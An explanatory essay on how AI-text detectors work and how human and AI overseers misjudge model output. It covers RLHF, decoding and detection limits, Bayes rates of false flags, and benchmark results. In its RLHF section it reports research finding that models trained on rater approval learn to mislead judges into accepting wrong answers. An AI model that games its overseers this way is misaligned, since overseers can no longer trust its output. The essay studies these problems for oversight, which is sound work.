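# Detectable but indistinguishable in quality: what overseers of AI output should rely on

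## What is an overseer judging when judging a text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that readers often rate about as highly as text by people. But detectors, which are programs that predict whether a person or an AI wrote a text, can separate much of that output from human writing. This matters to overseers, the people, institutions or AI systems that must decide whether to accept, reward or act on a model's output. An overseer can ask three questions about a text: whether a person or a machine wrote it (authorship), how good it seems to a judge who reads it without outside checks (perceived quality), and whether it is true or does what the request asked for, whatever judges think of it (correctness). Overseers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

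In 2024, radiation oncologists at European hospitals wrote down questions that came up in their daily work. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, gave 50 of these questions to three senior specialists and to OpenBioLLM-70B, a language model tuned for medicine. They shuffled the four answers to each question and sent them, without names, to the physicians who had asked. The physicians rated the specialists' answers 3.63 out of 5 on average and the model's 3.38, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also guessed who had written each answer, and were right about 78% of the specialists' answers and 72% of the model's. The model's answers were about twice as long, which probably helped the physicians identify many of them.

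Suppose that a specialist's answer and the model's answer to one question from that set both scored 4, that one of the two would harm a patient, and that a detector flags the model's answer as AI-written. (Nobody ran a detector in the study, and several detectors lose accuracy on texts this short.) The physicians marked 8 of the model's 50 answers (16%) and 19 of the specialists' 150 (13%) as potentially harmful. Those shares include poorly rated answers, so they are only a rough guide to a pair with equal scores. But on these numbers, the flag should barely change anyone's guess, and the harmful answer could easily be the specialist's.

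### How the three come apart

In the oncology study, perceived quality and apparent harm were roughly level across the specialists and the model. However, 50 questions are too few to establish that two sources are equal, and one of the three specialists scored significantly higher than the model. Equal overall scores can also hide differences on specific criteria. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians who did not know the source gave human and AI reports on medical dilemmas the same overall median, 4.0 out of 5, but rated the human reports higher for reliability and clarity.

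Texts from the same source can differ in correctness and still seem equally good to readers. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students received AI feedback on their physics solutions and rated how correct it was. The 27 students whose feedback was right gave it 4.3 out of 5 on average, and the 9 whose feedback was wrong gave it 4.0. With only nine students in the second group, the study could have missed a real difference. A larger, older experiment had a similar result, though it used GPT-3, which has long been superseded. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians sorted AI answers to real patients' questions by accuracy, and laypeople then judged these answers alongside doctors' answers. The laypeople accepted as valid 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of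 the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, named a collapsed lung as the usual cause and described the drainage tube that treats it. The model answered that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which a worried reader could take for the more careful reply.

The perceived quality of an answer can change even when the answer does not. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. The judges read one model's answers together with the reasoning that led to each. When the experimenters inserted four factual statements that broke the flow of the reasoning, almost every judge accepted fewer of the same answers. People seem to respond to fluency in a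 similar way. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) discusses work by Martindale and Carpuat, who found that readers reacted strongly to clumsy machine translation and much less to translation that was smooth but inaccurate.

### Who the overseers are

Some overseers are raters, whose comparisons of answers become training data. Others are evaluators who test a model before its release, editors and peer reviewers who decide what to publish, or ordinary users who can't check the answers they get. AI judges increasingly stand in for all of these groups because they are cheap. All of them work mostly from the text in front of them, and expertise helps less than one might hope. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a survey by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did no better than chance at judging whether a person or an AI had written an abstract.

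Mistakes about a text's correctness are more worrying than mistakes about its authorship, which may not matter much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models' written judgments looked formally correct at first, even to the expert jury, but a closer reading found statutes that do not exist and real provisions applied to unrelated points. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

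Users do no better. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students read several models' solutions to digital circuit problems and said which model had got each one right. On seven questions where no model matched the official solution, students still labelled a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. Asking which model was right may have nudged them to name one, so the figure probably overstates how often students would approve a wrong answer shown alone.

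Automatic scores can have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a near-zero correlation (0.08) across individual answers between an answer's relevance to a legal question and its correctness. An institution that filtered legal answers by relevance would therefore do little to screen out incorrect ones.

### How a model writes and how a detector sorts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next token according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the process repeats. After "The president of the United States in 2006 was", for instance, one would expect most of the probability to fall on "George". The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

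P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The first and largest stage of training adjusts the model to assign high probability to real text, mostly from the web. This stage favors true continuations only to the extent that they are also likely.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and a detector is a classifier with two categories, AI and human. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set out the standard measures. The detector gives each text a score s between 0 and 1, and whoever uses it picks a threshold τ. A text that scores at or above τ gets a flag. Then:

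- detection rate = Pr[s ≥ τ | an AI wrote the text]
- false-alarm rate = Pr[s ≥ τ | a person wrote the text]
- AUROC = Pr[a random AI text scores higher than a random human text]

Suppose three AI passages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human passages score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches two of the three AI passages and flags no human ones. At 0.3, it catches all three but also flags one human passage. A school that especially wants to avoid false accusations will prefer the higher threshold.

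AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of threshold by looking only at the ranking. Of the nine possible pairs of one AI passage and one human passage, the AI passage scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. For Pangram, the strongest of the four detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested, the figure never fell below 0.998, according to Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*

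The raw score is harder to interpret. Pangram's best threshold for separating AI from human text was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 0.2362 on news, so a score of 0.1 should not be read as a 10% chance that an AI wrote the text. These measures check only whether the detector identified who wrote the text, not whether the text is correct.

### How ratings become training

A model trained only to predict the next token continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to a prompt about the president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both name the right president but differ in how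 they reply, and much of that difference comes from post-training, which covers everything done to a model after this first stage of next-token training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training in which overseers' judgements matter most. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train the language model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions at all. Next, raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score, higher for the sort of answer raters prefer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

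Comparing answers by preference suits requests with no right answer, such as Lambert's example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where the judge has little but preference to go on. On factual questions, the preferred answer is only better than the others shown. All of them may be wrong, and the comparison still counts as good training data.

In post-training, developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as well as RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as the answer to a math problem, and the reward depends on that check. Where no such check exists, developers have to rely on raters' approval or a model that predicts it.

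Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that RLHF tends to blur: whether an output is correct, whether a human judge with limited time calls it correct, and what score it gets from the training reward. They measure correctness against gold labels, which are trusted verdicts. For questions about long passages, three to five people settled the right answer without a time limit. For programming problems, the researchers ran an average of 34 tests on each program.

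Outside such tasks, gold labels need more care. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They agreed closely on which answers they preferred, almost always the physicians', but poorly about errors in general. In the same 70 physician answers, one evaluator found factual errors in 4, another in 5 and the third in 12.

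### Two error rates with one name

In the literature, "false positive rate" refers to two different mistakes. One is a false alarm, where a detector flags a text that a person wrote, and the other is a wrong approval, where a rater accepts an incorrect output as correct.

| | False-alarm rate | Wrong-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Who errs | A detector | A human or AI judge |
| Out of which texts | Those that people wrote | Those that are incorrect |
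| The mistake | Flagging the text as AI | Accepting the text as correct |
| Sources that use "false positive rate" for it | Jabarian and Imas; Epoch AI | Wen and colleagues |

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ran 495 human-written passages through three AI detectors, and two of them flagged none. That result is reassuring for writers who fear a false accusation, but it is no evidence that readers rarely approve wrong answers. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, readers approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF.

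### What the detector picks up

In the oncology example, judges cannot rank two outputs, but a detector can still tell them apart. This is the difficult case for an overseer, who must work out whether the detector is picking up something the judges should care about.

A text can be detectable as AI output without being any worse for it. For example, a developer can build a watermark into a model's output, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that a matching program can find later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested a watermark designed to preserve quality. It compared user feedback on nearly 20 million watermarked and ordinary replies from Google's Gemini and found no loss of quality.

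Ordinary detectors have no planted pattern to look for. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human texts in five genres. They kept only continuations close in length to the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Since machines wrote both sets, these detectors respond largely to a style that post-training adds, rather than to machine authorship as such.

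It is less clear whether that style should concern an overseer. It may be only phrasing and layout, with no bearing on whether a dose or a line of code is right. But post-training also pushes outputs toward what raters approve, and raters approve some wrong answers, so the style could be a sign that a text's good ratings deserve less trust. It could also accompany better answers, since post-training now includes rewards for results that a program has checked. The detection rates are compatible with all three possibilities.

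## Why can a classifier see a difference that readers miss?

Suppose the word "that" makes up 1.0% of the words people write and 1.5% of the words a language model writes. In a 500-word text, a person will use it 5 times on average and the model 7.5 times. No reader would notice the difference, and counting would not help much, because the count in any one text typically varies by two or three by chance. In 20,000 words, the averages are 200 and 300, and the typical chance variation (the standard deviation) is only about 14 for the person and 17 for the model. The gap of 100 is six to seven standard deviations, so counting this one word would almost always identify the writer.

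A detector seldom gets 20,000 words from one writer, but it can count many different words at once. If it counted forty, each with a gap of this size and each varying independently of the others, a 500-word text would provide about as much evidence as "that" alone provides in 20,000 words. In real writing one word choice affects the next, so the detector would need more than forty, but it can count thousands of words, phrases and constructions.

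Some measured gaps are larger than this invented one. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which post-trained models used nominalizations (nouns made from other words, such as "assessment") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often. Readers may learn to spot extreme cases, such as GPT-4o's use of "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Moderate gaps are harder to spot because people also differ from each other. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes a study of news writing by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, in which human writers differed more from each other than from any of the models. A model's style can therefore be close to the human average, and a reader who sees only one passage has little reason to find it odd.

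### The limit on any detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two sources of text are. Write P_H(x) for the probability that a person produces the text x, and P_A(x) for the probability that the AI does. Then

TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible text. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both.

For example, the task might be to reply to someone who has done you a favor, with only three possible replies, all of them normal. People write "Thank you" 50% of the time, "Thanks" 30% and "Cheers" 20%. The model writes "Thank you" 70% of the time and "Thanks" 30%, and never writes "Cheers". The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the total variation distance (TV), which is half their sum, is 0.2.

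Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives what this number means for detection. Suppose that people and the AI are equally likely to be the source, and that an ideal detector has both probabilities for every text. Its best rule is to pick whichever source gives the text the higher probability. It errs when the text came from the less likely source, so each text x adds ½ × min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} to the error rate. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b − |a − b|), and each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the minimums add up to 1 − TV. Therefore

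lowest possible error rate = ½ × (1 − TV)

In the thank-you example, even the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time when judging a single reply. A detector that never errs is possible only if the TV is exactly 1, which means the AI could never produce any text that a person might write.

The same formula shows how evidence builds up in the case of "that". If each word is an independent draw, the best detector that looks only at this word does as follows:

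| Words of text | Average uses (person, model) | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010, 0.015 | 0.005 | 50.3% |
| 500 | 5, 7.5 | 0.39 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 20, 30 | 0.69 | 84% |
| 20,000 | 200, 300 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

In 2023 two groups of researchers drew nearly opposite lessons from this mathematics. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one:

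AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the false-alarm rate plus the share of AI texts that the detector misses is at least 1 − TV, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. The formula gives the area under the best curve possible within that limit. With a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.595, hardly better than the 0.5 of a random guess. Even the ideal detector may fall short of the ceiling, as it does for the thank-you replies, where the ceiling is 0.68 and the ideal detector reaches 0.63. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV may shrink as models improve, which would make reliable detection harder.

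Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but disputed the conclusion, because TV depends on how much text the detector gets. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for example, can collect many posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as more are added, provided the TV between single posts isn't zero. By their estimate, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is measured on single samples. If a new model halved that TV, the detector would need about four times as many samples, which is often manageable.

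They also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. When a simple word-counting classifier got two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That increase seems too large, because a second independent passage should raise the AUROC to only about 0.81 if the classifier's scores follow a bell curve. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers built the pairs. Still, the theory does predict an increase, and they found the same trend with longer texts and with ready-made detectors.

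Schnell thinks the two results are compatible, because one concerns sources becoming more alike and the other concerns how much evidence a remaining difference can provide. But neither result establishes how well detection works in practice. More text can't make an ideal detector less accurate, but its error will approach zero only if the two sources keep differing as the text goes on. Human writing also has no single distribution, since a mathematician's proof and a schoolchild's exam answer have little in common statistically, and a model's output changes with the prompt. A detector that separates one human source from one AI source may do badly on another pair, so the accuracy of real detectors has to be measured rather than derived.

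### What one text cannot show

Counting explains part of a detector's advantage. The rest comes from information that readers don't have, namely what else the model tends to write.

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) uses a thought experiment to isolate a difference that readers miss. In it, people choose evenly from a set of good sentences. One model does the same, while a second always repeats a single sentence from the set. A judge who is familiar with human writing but not with the models sees a good sentence either way, and can only guess whether a person or a model wrote it.

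Now suppose that the set holds 100 sentences, and that a classifier has a record of what the second model produces. It can label the repeated sentence as AI and the other 99 as human. It will be wrong only when a person writes the repeated sentence, which happens in 1% of the human texts and 0.5% of all texts. An expert could study that sentence at length without finding any sign that AI wrote it, because the fault is the model's lack of range and not anything in the sentence.

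A classifier can flag a text because its source lacks variety, even if this doesn't make the text any worse. The lack of variety becomes a practical problem when someone needs many different outputs, such as a set of exam questions or a range of hypotheses. A reader could discover it by comparing many outputs, but overseers usually judge only one or two answers at a time.

Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that an ideal classifier needs just two numbers about each text. If people and the model are equally likely sources, Bayes' rule gives

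probability that a person wrote x = P_H(x) / (P_H(x) + P_A(x))

Once P_H(x) and P_A(x) are known, the grammar, tone and topic of the text give no further information about whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers have a reasonable sense of P_H(x), since they know roughly what people tend to write, but very little sense of P_A(x).

HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) is a score based on this result. It takes P_A from the model, as the log probability of the sentence divided by its length. P_H can't be measured directly, so 20 crowdworkers rate how typical the sentence is, and their average rating is the substitute. On sentences from Reddit, that average had a surprisingly high correlation of 0.92 with the log of the sentence's actual frequency. A classifier then takes 100 human and 100 AI sentences and predicts the source of each from the 16 sentences closest to it on these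 two numbers. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 0 means perfect separation and 1 means the classifier does no better than chance.

Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a second score, HUSE-Q, for quality. Any further separation that the model's probabilities make possible must come from something the raters missed, and Hashimoto and colleagues count it as a lack of diversity:

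HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

"Quality" here means that crowdworkers found a sentence typical, which is close to perceived quality.

### Buying quality with variety

A model's output depends on its probabilities and on the decoding method, the rule developers choose for picking each next token from those probabilities. The simplest rule draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. This rule picks poor tokens fairly often because, although each is very unlikely, there are many of them. If 5% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that don't fit, a 50-token passage has a 92% chance of containing at least one.

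Most decoding methods therefore shift probability toward the likelier tokens. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, give the standard definitions:

- Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature T below 1 favors likely tokens, and one above 1 favors unlikely ones.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens and drops the others.
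- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The group is small when the next word is obvious and large when many words would do.

Here is what the three do to an invented set of continuations of "The soup was":

| Next word | Unchanged | Temperature 0.7 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | 58.9% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
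| cold | 30% | 28.4% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| salty | 15% | 10.5% | 0 | 15.8% |
| purple | 5% | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |

All three make purple soup rarer or impossible, which readers will appreciate. They also make "hot" more frequent than the model's original probabilities would. A classifier can use that increase, even though no reader of a single text could object to it.

Hashimoto and colleagues measured this trade-off on a model that writes news headlines. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.92, which means that the accuracy of a classifier using only the human ratings fell from 71% to 54%. Judged by ratings alone, the headlines had become almost indistinguishable from human ones. But the combined score, HUSE, fell from 0.53 to 0.26, so the accuracy of a classifier using both numbers rose from 73.5% to 87%. The diversity score fell from 0.95 to 0.34.

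One human headline shows the kind of wording the model had lost. After the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed their president and general manager, a journalist wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Crowdworkers rated this headline exactly as typical as the model's own, but the model gave it an extremely low probability because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs. That low probability was evidence of a human author, even though raters had no grounds for telling the two headlines apart.

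The size of the effect varies by task. In casual dialogue, the same temperature change also raised HUSE-Q from 0.56 to 0.92, but HUSE fell only from 0.56 to 0.49. With 200 sentences per test, the drop in HUSE could easily be noise.

### When people and classifiers disagreed about GPT-2

HUSE requires the model's own probabilities, which outsiders often can't get, so a detector usually has to learn from examples of the model's output. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested how well this works and compared the result with human judgement. They generated text with GPT-2, then a leading model, in three ways: with unchanged probabilities, with top-k sampling (k = 40) and with nucleus sampling (p = 0.96). For each method, they trained a classifier on 250,000 AI excerpts and 250,000 excerpts from the web.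 The classifier was a version of BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapted for sorting text.

The human raters saw the first 16 tokens of an excerpt and guessed whether a person or an algorithm had written it. They guessed again each time the visible part doubled, up to 192 tokens. The first group, workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, got about half of the answers right even at full length, about what chance would give. They tended to trust the text, answering "human" more than 70% of the time when they were sure. The researchers then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them first. The students got 71% right on the longest excerpts, and the best of them exceeded 85%.

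The results by decoding method, for full-length excerpts, were:

| Decoding method | BERT classifier | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 77% |
| Unchanged probabilities | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the easiest for the classifier to detect and the hardest for people. People did better on nucleus sampling than on the unchanged probabilities, even though the unchanged probabilities let in more unlikely words, which would be expected to make AI text easier for people to spot. But the human test had only 50 AI excerpts per method, and Ippolito and colleagues treat these two methods as equally hard for raters, so the evidence for a reversal comes mainly from top-k.

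Word counts explain the top-k result well. At the start of an excerpt, the 500 most common tokens made up about 80% of top-k text, while it took at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share of human text. A classifier that counted tokens and ignored their order was 79% accurate on top-k text but about 60% accurate on text from the other two methods. BERT identified top-k text with over 80% accuracy from just 16 tokens, provided that the generating model had started without a human-written word.

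The students judged the passages by their meaning. For example, they caught one that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital" and others that wandered off topic. Top-k sampling removes many of the unlikely words that lead to such errors, but this also produces the skewed word counts that the classifier relies on.

The classifier also learned patterns specific to one sampling setting on one model, and nothing general about machine authorship. A version trained on top-k text scored 90% on new top-k text but 44% on text sampled from the model's unchanged probabilities, which is worse than guessing.

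### Does this still hold after RLHF?

These experiments date from 2019 and used models that made mistakes no current system would make. GPT-2 also had no RLHF. The explanation drawn from them has two parts that need separate checks. The first is that concentrating a model's output on likely words makes the output easier to detect. The second is that something still concentrates the output of today's models, even though they no longer need a low temperature to stay coherent.

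The evidence supports the first part well, within limits. Dubois and colleagues took 2,000 human texts and generated counterparts with Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, under 37 decoding settings. They then ran Binoculars, a detector that scores how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Its AUROC was 0.99 with top-k sampling at k = 10, but 0.64 at k = 1,000. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) also found that several detection methods get worse as sampling broadens.

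At high temperatures, Dubois and colleagues found the opposite of the 2019 result, with a detector failing on text that a reader would easily have recognized as machine-written. At a temperature of 1.3, the model produced gibberish, and Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.002, which means that it ranked almost every piece of gibberish as more human than the real human texts. It did so because it treats unpredictable writing as human, and gibberish is very unpredictable. A classifier that the researchers trained on a mixture of all the settings had an accuracy of at least 95% on each, but this dropped to 72% on average when they switched to news articles from a different source.

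RLHF and the rest of post-training seem to narrow what most models write. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the openings of published short stories and compared the published next sentence with the model's. A sentence scored higher the less probable its words were under the model. The published sentences scored two to four times as high as the models' own. That gap alone is weak evidence of narrowing, because text sampled from a model tends to be probable under that model. The stronger evidence is that post-training widened the gap in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons between base and post-trained versions, depending on the measure. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the ratio on stories from *The New Yorker* rose from 2.2 to 3.9.

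Sui sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and excluded no tokens, so the decoding method cannot explain the narrowing. In most of these models, post-training has narrowed the probabilities themselves, whereas in 2019 a developer had to narrow the output with a decoding setting.

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, come closest to repeating the 2019 comparison with RLHF in place of a sampling setting. They compared three versions of Llama-7B on following instructions: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and that second version after RLHF. An AI judge preferred their answers to those of a much stronger model 1%, 9% and 21% of the time, respectively. As approval increased, the AUROC of the detector Fast-DetectGPT also rose, from 0.68 to 0.80 to 0.91, while the share of distinct word sequences in the output fell from 0.42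 to 0.24 to 0.18.

This evidence is limited because the answers also got much longer at each step, and detectors do better on longer texts. Each test used only 100 AI and 100 human texts. On a second task, answering questions from a forum where answers often include code, Fast-DetectGPT's score fell with training, from 0.91 to 0.84. Still, length is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Anand and colleagues found a large gap between base and post-trained models even in texts of similar length. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly found that the model that best matched the range of human styles was a base version of Llama 3.1.

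The narrowing may do some harm to individual texts, at least in fiction. Sui scored the continuations with an AI model trained on expert writers' preferences, and the more surprising ones tended to score higher. The correlations were only around 0.1, so a reader could hardly notice the effect in one sentence.

Two model families in Sui's study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, were exceptions and showed no significant widening after post-training. Training can even remove the marks that people associate with AI. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write on ten essay topics. In about 8,200 words, the base version used four em dashes and 28 pieces of markdown, the symbols that chatbots use for headings and bullet points. The tuned version used no em dashes and five pieces of markdown.

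## How accurate are AI-text detectors, and what does a flag mean?

Detectors that work without a watermark differ in what they measure. The simplest ones run the text through a language model and measure how well the model predicts it. The usual score is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token was, on average, about as hard for the model as choosing among ten equally likely options. Since models favor likely tokens, low perplexity suggests an AI author. But people write predictable text too, especially if they follow a template or have a small vocabulary. Binoculars is meant to correct for this by dividing the text's log perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. A predictable topic should lower both numbers. According to Epoch AI,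 GPTZero combines perplexity with burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within a text.

Trained classifiers such as Pangram learn from many texts labeled "human" or "AI", without anyone specifying what to look for. Pangram's developers credit its low false-alarm rate to hard-negative mining, in which they run the classifier on human texts, add the ones it wrongly flags to the training data, and train again. Each round focuses the training on the human writing that looks most like AI output.

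Stylometric detectors use a short list of features that a person can interpret. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, gave a simple classifier 14 of them, including sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. The classifier was right 92% of the time on human texts mixed with texts from eight downloadable models, but only 79% of the time when all the AI texts came from GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model.

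General-purpose AI models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models whether a person or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It also flagged one of 9,687 English human texts, while Pangram flagged none. One of the coauthors works for Pangram, but the result hardly favors the company, since a chatbot did about as well as its product. The ability is recent, as GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right only 55% of the time on a smaller sample.

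A detector's method is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of them, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four older scores based on token probabilities each flagged at least 99.8%. The trained classifiers ranged from 17% to 93%. A detector that flags everything may just have a badly placed threshold, which a user could correct with suitable human texts. Moving the threshold would not have helped one free detector in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026), which flagged 81% of human passages in Kazakh. Its AUROC was 0.29, so it usually ranked human text as more AI-like than machine text.

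### Plain prompts and imitation

The 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test were about 500 words long and came from 99 well-known authors, five passages each, with equal shares of blogs, fiction and scientific writing from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject of its choice. For the second, it got only a short prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages. Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on all of them:

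| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| – fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| – blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| – scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

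Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai were all nearly perfect when the AI was given plain prompts. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, and Anand and colleagues also found it more prone than other detectors to flag human writing. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

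Epoch AI tested a mild form of imitation, with five sample passages in the prompt. It did not test paraphrasing tools, manual editing, or models trained on an author's books. Deliberate disguise can make detectors miss far more AI text than these figures suggest, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence of a human author when the writer has a reason to hide the use of AI.

Scientific writing was the hardest genre for every detector, possibly because its conventions limit a writer's choices and so give a detector fewer clues. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, studied an extreme case, mathematical proofs. They removed passages from papers written before ChatGPT, gave AI models the rest of each paper, and asked them to write the missing passage in the same style. On text extracted from PDFs, Pangram 4 caught 69% of the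 ordinary prose that frontier models wrote but only 32% of the proofs. Pangram's developers had left mathematical prompts out of their own evaluation.

Yet the proofs did contain clues. Huang and colleagues trained their own detector, SnapJudge, on images of such passages, and it caught 92% of the frontier models' proofs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Much of the difficulty with scientific text may therefore come from what the detector was trained on, so an overseer who mostly reads one unusual kind of text should test a detector on that kind before relying on it.

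### What share of flags is right?

Someone who has just received a flag needs to know the share of flagged texts that AI wrote, which the false-alarm rate alone does not give. Bayes' rule connects the two. If b is the share of all texts that AI wrote (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, but a sample that size can't establish that its true false-alarm rate is zero. A reasonable upper limit is 0.6%, because at that rate Pangram would still flag none of 495 human passages about 5% of the time (0.994⁴⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

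Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts with a detector that has this false-alarm rate and catches 90% of AI texts, about what Pangram and GPTZero achieved on imitations. If 5% of the texts are AI-written, the detector catches 450 of those 500 and wrongly flags 57 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 89% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-written, it catches 90 and wrongly flags about 59, so about 60% of its flags are right. Catching every AI text would raise those figures only to 90% and 63%, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the share of AI texts caught.

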